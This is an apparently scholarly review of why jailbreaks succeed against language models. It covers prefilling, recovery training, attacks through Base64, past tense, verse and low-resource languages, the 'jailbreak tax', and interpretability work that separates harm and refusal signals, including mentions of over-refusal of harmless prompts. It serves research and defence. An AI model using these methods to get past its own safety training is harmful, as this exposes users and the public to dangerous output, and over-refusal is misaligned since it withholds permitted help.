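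In the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the prompt disguised the subject of a harmful request. The user's message told the model to explain how to make something, but the word for the dangerous object appeared only in the model's own answer. The model did not connect that word with the instruction in time, so it began to comply. The pressure to finish its sentence coherently then delayed the refusal. The researchers distinguish the disguise, which prevented an immediate refusal, from the model's apparent difficulty in stopping once it had started. They link the disguise to the failure of generalization that Wei and colleagues described, and the difficulty in stopping to prefilling.

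A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a similar disguise that failed. It found that once the model's first words signalled a refusal, the same pressure to continue coherently kept it refusing. The model also refused a harmless version that asked how to detect a bomb, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. When the researchers suppressed a group of features associated with refusing, the model finished the sentence with "bomb detection", which described the question correctly. The pressure to continue coherently can evidently sustain a mistaken refusal as well as a harmful answer.

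One traced example can show that a mechanism operated in one model on one prompt, but not how many jailbreaks depend on it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that jailbreaks are diverse enough that the explanation of one may not apply to another. The follow-up supports this warning. The researchers had expected the model to refuse the disguised request that failed as a jailbreak for the same reason it refused the plain one, that it recognized a request to make a bomb. The tracing pointed to a different cause, most of which lay in parts of the computation that the method could not interpret. Anthropic asked readers to treat the follow-up as preliminary work, like the results colleagues share at a lab meeting.

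### Training a model to turn back

If models are rarely trained to abandon a harmful answer, an obvious remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to produce the refusal, half the time directly after the request and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. In the second case, the answer breaks off abruptly and the text makes little sense as prose, so human writers would be unlikely to produce it. To limit changes to the model's other behaviour, the researchers also trained it on harmless instructions, using its own earlier answers as the targets.

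Retraining made the model much more resistant to attacks that start its answer with harmful text. Their success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent when the harmful opening was five tokens long, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent when it was 40 tokens long. The model also became more resistant to attacks that had not appeared in its training, such as GCG, which searches automatically for a string of text that makes a compliant opening more likely. GCG's success rate on the same set of instructions fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent, so the protection was clearly strongest against the kind of attack that the training imitated. Helpfulness declined slightly. On a general test, judges preferred the retrained model to an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent before retraining.

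The training objective affects how well a model learns from such examples. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, criticize DPO because it responds to the margin between a refusal and a harmful answer. Once the refusal has gained somewhat more than the harmful answer, the training signal fades, even if the refusal is still improbable. They replaced DPO with two objectives, one that raises the probability of refusing after a partly harmful answer and one that lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A weighted version emphasizes words such as "cannot" that mark the switch from answering to refusing.

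On Llama-3-8B, the weighted version reduced the success rate of prefilling from 54.7 to 3.4 percent. Training on recovery examples left it at 21.0 percent with DPO and 7.1 percent with ordinary supervised training, which is essentially the method of Qi and colleagues. Most of the improvement therefore came from the recovery examples, with a smaller gain from the new objectives. The changes to the model's predictions were also spread more evenly over the first 20 tokens than under DPO without recovery examples. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 40.9 to 44.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because a randomly chosen opening from a harmful answer may contain nothing harmful yet, so the model may learn to refuse after harmless words.

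A model can learn deeper refusals without these artificial examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training others had removed. They kept the standard DPO objective and ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe responses, but presented the pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer already resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. After each stage, the trained model became the reference model for the next, so the penalty for departing from the reference increasingly preserved safety behaviour the model had already learned.

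The average success rate across five attacks fell from 37.4 percent with standard DPO on the same data to 20.9 percent, with almost no over-refusal on XSTest. Kumar and colleagues also measured how strongly training had suppressed each word of an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction in log-probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe word about 27 times less likely than before training, and a reduction of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Prefilling still succeeded between 15 and 29 percent of the time, depending on the model. Suppressing the words of one harmful answer leaves many other ways to phrase it, so the suppression figure overstates the protection.

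### Whether deeper refusal removes the conflict

Recovery training mostly changes where in the answer the conflict is decided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with harmful openings much longer than those in the training examples. They gave a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four benchmarks, and it refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time. The same model without recovery training almost never refused, so the training clearly helped well beyond the openings it was designed for. Still, refusals became less frequent as the openings grew longer, and Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the alignment. Their test counted a refusal only if certain key phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so it would not count cases where the model drifted away from the harmful subject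 without saying so.

Their own method makes the model decide again whether to refuse as the answer proceeds, without changing its weights. In chat models, a short marker opens the assistant's turn, and safety training has repeatedly paired that marker with refusals. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system inserts the marker into a side copy of the unfinished answer and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the real answer. On the same 500-token test, Gemma refused between 79 and 94 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to above 95 percent.

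The log-odds formula suggests why this works. A refusal is unlikely in the middle of a harmful answer but common directly after a marker that opens a new turn. Inserting the marker therefore raises the reference model's odds of refusing, so the same training can be enough to produce a refusal. The model still tends to continue what it has begun, but the marker temporarily keeps that tendency from making a refusal less likely.

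A second version skips the extra writing and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker. It caught at least 99.7 percent of the 500-token cases on Gemma and wrongly stopped 0.4 percent of answers to harmless XSTest prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily just after the prompt and separated as the answer grew longer. When the first few words determine whether a model refuses, the outcome therefore depends on the point where the evidence of harm is weakest. The information that would justify a refusal often appears later in the answer, but ordinary generation makes little use of it.

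Even with repeated checks, some harmful words may reach the user before a check stops the answer, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the checks off. The checks also depend on the model recognizing harm in the text so far.

Lyu and colleagues argue that deeper safety training is an incomplete goal, because a model's tendency to continue what it has started operates at every position in an answer. Developers can't train that tendency away, since a model needs it to stay on a subject and finish its sentences. Earlier turns of a conversation can also push a model toward complying before the answer begins. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attackers who led Llama-3-8B toward a harmful request over several turns succeeded 52.1 percent of the time against the original model and 44.7 percent against the model retrained with the weighted objectives. That training had nearly eliminated successful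 prefilling but made little difference here, possibly because its examples included no long conversations. A different method, which modifies the model's internal representations to block harmful output, lowered the success rate for these conversations to 21.3 percent, although prefilling still succeeded against it 33.8 percent of the time.

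## How mismatched generalization leaves inputs that safety training does not reach

Recovery training helps because it includes half-written harmful answers, which ordinary safety training leaves out. Safety training also leaves out many kinds of prompt that the model can understand. Wei and colleagues called this gap mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many languages, encodings, file formats and writing styles, while developers have to assemble safety examples deliberately. The model still responds to inputs they miss, "but without safety considerations".

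Safety examples leave open how a model will treat prompts that differ from them. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a plainly worded question in English. A model could fit these examples by learning to refuse whenever it recognizes a harmful purpose or whenever it sees the typical wording. Training rewards both rules equally, and they lead to different behaviour only on other kinds of prompt. In the invented example from the log-odds formula, if the learned reward gap vanishes on an unfamiliar input, the log-odds of refusing return to the reference model's −3, and the chance of refusing falls to about 5 percent. Unlike an attack through competing objectives, such a prompt doesn't need to make refusal an unlikely continuation or include an instruction that conflicts with refusing.

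### Encoded requests

The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues reasoned that large models learn to read it during pretraining, while safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. They encoded their 32 curated requests and asked for the answers in Base64 too. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, and includes controls that used Base64 for only the request or only the answer. The last column gives the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs that the researchers labelled unclear.

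| Encoded part | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Request only | 9% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% | 91% |
| Both | 34% | 38% | 3% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attack because it could not read the encoding. It also failed on a harmless control question encoded the same way. GPT-4 could read the encoding and was less likely to refuse encoded requests than plain ones, so in this case the more capable model had a vulnerability that the weaker one lacked.

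In the control experiments, where only the request was encoded, GPT-4 gave 3 harmful answers out of 32, compared with 1 for the plain requests, and Claude gave none. Both models refused nearly all the others, so their safety training covered most encoded requests when the answer was in plain text. The attack became effective only when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends on what it has already written in its answer. Qi and colleagues later measured this dependence on opening words. A model that has learned to refuse with a few stock phrases has presumably had little practice writing them in Base64. The figures of 34 and 38 percent therefore reflect shallow alignment as well as unfamiliar input.

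Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models become more capable. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and 62 percent of its outputs under that attack were unclear, but they thought GPT-5 might manage it. Each new form of text a model can read gives attackers another way to write a harmful request, and they can combine these forms. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they guard, which they called safety-capability parity, because a filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

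In the same experiment, however, the more capable models were better protected against two attacks that all three models could interpret. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97 percent of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75 percent for GPT-4 and none for Claude. A hostile system prompt succeeded 88 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 53 percent on GPT-4.

### Model scale and robustness

A new ability makes a model vulnerable only if the model does not also learn to refuse harmful requests that use it. Larger models have more abilities, but they may also generalize better from their safety examples, so the effect of size on vulnerability has to be measured.

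Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). For most of the tests, they trained the models as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They searched automatically for short strings of text that would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

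Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing model size more than fiftyfold over the middle of the range made the attack more successful. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

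The results were more encouraging for models that had undergone safety training. Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests the models had initially refused, and the attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each safety example. Their experiments with adversarial training, which adds successfully attacked examples to the training data, support that explanation. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

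Larger models were also better at resisting attacks that differed from those in training, but only when the attacks were still fairly close to the training examples. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on spam emails with the attacking string at the end, then tested them with the string 90 percent of the way through the text. The larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

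Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence require. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain the same success rate by less than doubling its own. However, larger models took more computation to attack, and if that trend continued, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

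These experiments don't directly test the prediction that new abilities bring new vulnerabilities, because a string of text can mislead a classifier that has no new ability. Attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour are more relevant, since they depend on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which these attacks often worked better on larger models. Larger models seem to better resist attacks that resemble the safety data, but abilities that the data do not cover can still bring new weaknesses.

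### Rewording in ordinary English

Safety training can fail to generalize to everyday English as well as to rarely used formats like Base64. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each request. According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1 percent of the original requests, but it answered at least one rewritten version of 88 percent of them. The latter figure was 65 and 73 percent under two other scoring methods. Under the GPT-4 judge, the rate rose from 0 to 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27 percent for Llama-3 8B. Developers have since replaced these models.

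On GPT-4o, a single attempt succeeded for 57 percent of the requests. If every request had the same 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, 20 attempts would have succeeded for practically all of them, so some requests must be much more resistant than others. For most models, the attack succeeded least often on requests about subjects such as harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain conspicuous words, which are often enough to produce a refusal. If so, the models were partly responding to the words in a request rather than to its purpose.

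Rewriting the requests in the future tense was less effective than using the past tense, with success rates of 61 percent on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would be a gap in coverage. Models may also treat questions about history as more innocent, which would be a judgment about the request, and often a sensible one, since historians and journalists have good reasons to ask about past crimes.

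OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, provide some evidence for the second explanation. In successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. In these cases, the model had not simply failed to understand an unfamiliar input. The attack worked on 78 percent of requests to o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker.

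Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fill the gap. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5 percent of the training data and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74 percent to 0. But refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3 to 22 percent. With refusals at 2 percent of the data, the attack still succeeded 24 percent of the time and over-refusal was only 6 percent. Refusal therefore generalized well to new requests in the form that the examples used. (Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to a request and its disguised version, aims for a broader repair.)

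Verse produced similar failures in models released a year later. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and gave them to 25 models from nine providers. Of the responses, 62 percent were unsafe. They also used a language model to convert 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse. The models gave unsafe answers to 8 percent of the prose versions and 43 percent of the verse versions. Three of the tested models labelled the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. One of those three had also converted the prompts into verse.

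The averages hide large differences between providers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.9 percent for prose requests to 72.0 percent for verse with DeepSeek's models, from 1.8 to 8.7 percent with OpenAI's, and from 2.1 to 5.2 percent with Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. GPT-5 can presumably understand a poem at least as well as DeepSeek's models can, so the ability to read a form does not by itself make a model vulnerable to requests in that form. The providers' training evidently matters, although Bisconti and colleagues used default settings, so separate filters may account for some of the difference.

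Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be safer because they cannot always recover the harmful request from a poem's metaphors. Results for the GPT-5 family fit this idea. The smallest model gave unsafe answers to 1.5 percent of prompts in verse, the next to 3.7 percent and the largest to 6.1 percent. OpenAI's open models show the opposite pattern, with 23.3 percent for the 20-billion-parameter version and 8.9 percent for the 120-billion-parameter version. Across these families, size does not reliably predict how safely a model responds to verse.

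The study also does not identify what makes verse effective. Rewriting a request as a poem changes its vocabulary, adds metaphor and puts it in a setting people associate with harmless writing. That setting could affect how a model judges the request, much as a historical framing does, even if the model is familiar with verse.

### Languages with little training data

Translating a request changes its form but leaves its meaning largely intact, so it is a more direct test of whether refusal generalizes. A language is low-resource if little text in it is available for training. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), translating harmful requests into low-resource languages had a success rate of 79 percent on GPT-4, compared with less than 15 percent for high-resource languages.

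More recent studies find the same pattern in other models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, complied with harmful requests in five languages. The model complied with 4.9 percent of requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreaks tend to succeed more often in low-resource languages on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, and attributes this to a heavy reliance on English-centred safety data. All three models date from 2024, so these results do not show how large the gap is in the newest commercial systems.

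A high compliance rate may include answers that are not useful. The 2026 review notes that models also follow instructions less reliably in lower-resource languages. A confused answer in Tajik may count as compliant even if it would help nobody.

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request in Tajik because it does not recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but does not act on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers three open models and 23 languages, argues for the second explanation. If that is correct, the models' understanding of harm carries over to these languages but their tendency to refuse does not. Developers might then need to strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal, rather than reteach the model what is harmful in every language. However, the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters,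 and the most advanced models may use different mechanisms, according to the study.

### Missing examples and thin coverage

Developers may have included some harmful past-tense questions in the safety data, but they are less likely to have included any in Base64. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* draws this kind of distinction by reserving "mismatched generalization" for regions of the pretraining data that the safety data leave out entirely. It uses "lack of robustness" for cases where the safety data cover a kind of harmful request but include too few examples for reliable refusal.

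The taxonomy similarly separates mismatches in the prompt from mismatches in the answer. A developer can check the prompt before the model responds, but this check may miss a mismatch that arises in the answer, as when someone prefills the first words.

When a model is trained to accept a new kind of input, such as images, large parts of that input may have no safety examples. Developers can collect images for pretraining from the web, but people usually have to produce the corresponding safety data by hand, so the model's ability to read images may grow faster than its safety training. An attacker can then put a written request inside an image, and the model may answer it even if it would refuse the same words as text.

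Distinguishing missing coverage from thin coverage helps in choosing a remedy, because missing coverage calls for a new kind of example and thin coverage calls for more of an existing kind. Outsiders have difficulty making this distinction for commercial models because they cannot see the safety data. Researchers can instead train an open model on known safety examples and observe how far the effects generalize.

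In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested models with harmful requests that break off mid-sentence. The models tended to finish the sentence, including the harmful content, and refuse only afterwards. The researchers sorted the unfinished phrases into nine categories by their role in the sentence, such as introducing a method, a sequence of steps or an example. Attack success varied widely between categories, and phrases that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction made the models safer than complete questions did.

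Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse immediately when a prompt contained an unfinished phrase from any of three categories. Of the three, only phrases that introduced a method saw a large improvement in the model's resistance to jailbreaks. Among the categories left out of training, resistance improved for one and fell somewhat for most of the others. The researchers suggest that the model learned to react to distinctive phrases but could not use phrases that are common in harmless text as a signal. The protection also failed to extend to new kinds of harmful content.

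When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same training, the model refused sooner, but attacks succeeded more often. They attribute this to a conflict with the model's existing habit of reinterpreting harmful requests safely rather than refusing them outright.

In the past-tense experiment, examples in the past tense protected GPT-3.5 Turbo against new requests in the same tense, but examples of unfinished sentences gave Llama much less protection against other unfinished sentences, even though a person would regard them all as the same trick. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will group attacks as people do. Kim and colleagues attribute the original weakness to the pressure to complete a sentence coherently, which is a case of competing objectives, so the weakness may have a different cause from the failure to repair it. Their scoring was also strict, since they counted any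 harmful content as a successful attack.

### Whether a disguise spoils the answer

Disguising a request in a way that safety training does not cover may also make it harder for the model to answer well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to read Base64 is an extreme case. If disguises usually had this effect, attack success rates would overstate the danger of gaps in safety training.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, devised a way to measure the loss. Grading instructions for a weapon requires expertise, and researchers rarely have access to a version of the model without safety training for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original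 accuracy that the attack removes:

tax = (accuracy without safety training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safety training

A jailbreak tax of 50 percent means that a model that originally got 90 percent of questions right gets 45 percent right when jailbroken. The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, so a jailbreak can have a low success rate and still have no tax.

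The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 92 percent of its accuracy in mathematics when a second model rewrote the prompt until the attack worked. Attacks that filled the prompt with examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly. Translation, the disguise most relevant to the language results, reduced its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 percent. Its own safety training made it refuse mathematics problems reworded to mention harmful subjects.

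Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. Most attacks lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy about as much at 405 billion parameters as at 8 or 70 billion. On that evidence, a developer might have expected the loss of accuracy to limit the damage from jailbreaks of future models too.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

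Much of the difference came from whether a model could decode the disguised request. In a review of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that models that decoded a cipher were much more likely to answer correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The performance loss from cipher attacks shrank gradually as models became more capable, while the loss from attacks without ciphers, such as role play, fell sharply from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4 and then stayed low. This extends the pattern that Wei and colleagues saw with Base64, in which a weak model fails to understand the request and a stronger one answers it. The strongest model also answers it nearly as well as it would answer a plain question.

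The newer study doesn't overturn all of the earlier one. It used jailbreaks with fixed templates and encodings that left the underlying question intact, and did not test the repeated rewriting that had produced the largest losses in 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and reported the best result for each jailbreak. A determined attacker might do the same, but reporting the best result makes the measured loss smaller. All their questions were multiple choice, so a model that understood nothing could still guess some answers correctly. They tested one family of models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions resemble losses on harmful ones.

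Zhu and colleagues also measured the loss in answer quality whether or not each jailbreak would get past a model's safeguards, and most of the 28 do not defeat Anthropic's current filters. The results therefore describe how well a model answers after a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed. They give good reason not to count on disguises to spoil the answers of capable models, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe.

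Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Across all five models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the set that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40 percent under some of the jailbreaks.

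## How to tell which cause is behind a given jailbreak

An attack success rate measures how often a model fails to refuse, and either cause can produce that failure. The model's internal representations should differ between the two. If objectives compete, the model should represent the request as harmful but answer it anyway, because another objective outweighed refusal. If safety training failed to generalize, the simplest expectation is that the model never represents the request as harmful.

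This test is an inference from the two hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not run it on closed models, so their evidence was indirect. Attacks they designed from each hypothesis worked, which makes the hypotheses useful for finding weaknesses, but an attack based on one hypothesis can succeed for a different reason.

### Reading a signal inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models. After each layer, it has several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers look for a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern that is stronger when some property is present.

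The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), they averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, scaled to a length of one, is the direction *v*. A prompt with activations *h* has the score *h·v*, which is larger the more its activations resemble those of the harmful set.

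Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v* removes the direction, and replacing it with *h* + λ*v* adds it with strength λ. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of thousands, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the score is 3, removing the direction leaves (0, 4), and adding it with strength 2 gives (5, 4). Arditi and colleagues found that models stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed and began refusing harmless ones when it was added. Interventions like these show that the information affects the answer, while a score shows only that it is present.

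The refusal direction alone can't be used to tell which of the two causes is behind a jailbreak. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in average activations that defines the direction could reflect either the harm in the request or the model's coming refusal. The test needs to measure harmfulness and refusal separately.

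### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate a model's signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal in three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. When the researchers left out the short markers between the user's message and the answer, refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 percent in Llama-2, from 96 to 59 percent in Llama-3 and from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen2. They suspected that the models form much of their refusal signal while reading the markers, after taking in the request.

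They therefore compared activations at the last word of the request with activations at the last marker. The informative cases were harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. Even in these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2 the two were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

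To check that the directions did what their names suggest, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so "No" sounded like a refusal but meant that the request was harmless. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harm direction had changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction had mostly made the model more likely to produce words that sound like a refusal.

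Adding the harm direction at the most effective layer also made Llama-3 refuse 94 percent of harmless requests, but the effect was much weaker in the other two models. A model can evidently represent harm strongly even when that representation has little effect on whether it refuses.

### What the signals show during an attack

Zhao and colleagues then measured whether each successful jailbreak prompt's activations at the end of the request were closer to those of typical harmful requests or typical harmless ones. They used this measure to detect harmful prompts, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is also the share of them in which the harm signal survived.

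| Type of jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated suffix (GCG) | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Template written around the request | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

By the proposed test, nearly all the suffix attacks look like cases of competing objectives, as do the template attacks on the Llama models. In these cases, the refusal signal had generally fallen while the harm signal remained. But in more than half of the successful persuasion attacks on Llama-2, and in a quarter to a third of those on the other models, the activations were closer to those of a harmless request.

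The percentages depend on where the researchers drew the line between harmful and harmless. They set it at equal similarity to both groups and acknowledge that the best boundary may lie elsewhere. Still, the detector correctly classified 79 to 100 percent of the harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not labeling everything harmful. Many over-refusals may therefore be other cases in which a model's refusal does not match its representation of harm.

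The earlier paper *JailbreakLens* (2024) argues the opposite, that jailbreaks work mainly by deceiving the model about whether a request is harmful, although it also found prompts that the model still recognized as harmful up to the final layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that studies might disagree because researchers have often taken their measurements at the last marker. A jailbreak may resemble a harmless request there simply because the model is about to answer both.

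In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, Yin and colleagues studied how attacks affect attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. During successful attacks, some heads in early layers stopped contributing to the refusal direction, while others in middle layers stayed active or became more so. Suppressing only eight of the early heads raised the rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests from 0 to over 95 percent. So an attack could succeed even while the harm-related signal in the middle layers remained.

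Yin and colleagues demonstrated one way to defeat a refusal, but most jailbreaks may work differently. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded only 378 usable successes on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3. They also started from the refusal direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right about what that direction represents, the surviving signal may be partly a tendency to refuse rather than recognition of harm.

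*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes something closer to an actual competition. It examines an attack that exploits the model's tendency to continue text, and identifies one group of attention heads that supports this tendency and another that supports safety. It proposes strengthening the safety heads and counteracting the continuation heads while the model runs.

### A causal study of roleplay

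Roleplay is a good case for the test because the harmful request is often stated openly. Wei and colleagues attributed popular roleplay jailbreaks to competing objectives because these prompts give detailed instructions for playing a character and often specify how the answer should begin.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took harmful requests from two standard benchmarks and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, on the same topic and in the same form. They placed both versions inside four roleplay settings, such as a military intelligence exercise. The models refused 41 to 99 percent of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, they refused an average of between 0 and 10 percent.

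To follow the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Call this difference *r* for plain requests and δ for requests inside a roleplay. The share of the original signal that survives is

(δ·*r*) / (*r·r*)

A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as it was without roleplay, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction. Three models allowed a comparison. In their later layers, when roleplay had overturned a refusal, the value was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the answer. When the model refused despite the roleplay, the value at the markers was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss between the request and the markers "safety-relay attenuation".

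This looks like the pattern expected from competing objectives, but it has another possible explanation. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the request cannot reflect anything later in the prompt. In these roleplays, the task, the rules and the output instructions all came after the request. The signal at the request shows that the opening of the roleplay did not hide the harm. But if the later text led the model to represent the request as harmless, that could produce the same drop before the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the two positions receive different context and do not claim to have identified how the signal is lost.

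Their interventions provide stronger evidence that activations just before the answer affect refusal. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100 percent of the cases where roleplay had removed it. Removing the corresponding signal from plain harmful requests stopped the model from refusing up to 97 percent of them. These results are exploratory because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests.

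In a later experiment on requests kept aside for testing, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with what those heads produced when the fictional scenario was absent. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 50 to 63). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Putting the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads explain only part of the scenario's influence.

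The researchers also added and removed parts of the roleplay. Averaged over all four models, adding a scenario to a prompt with task and output instructions raised harmful answers by 38 points. Adding those instructions to a scenario raised them by 54 points, and adding a persona to a prompt with both raised them by 12. The large effect of ordinary instructions fits the competing objectives explanation well.

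Some of the edits made the models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Shifting activations toward those of a prompt without the scenario raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. An edit like this can restore refusal without making it depend again on whether the request is harmful.

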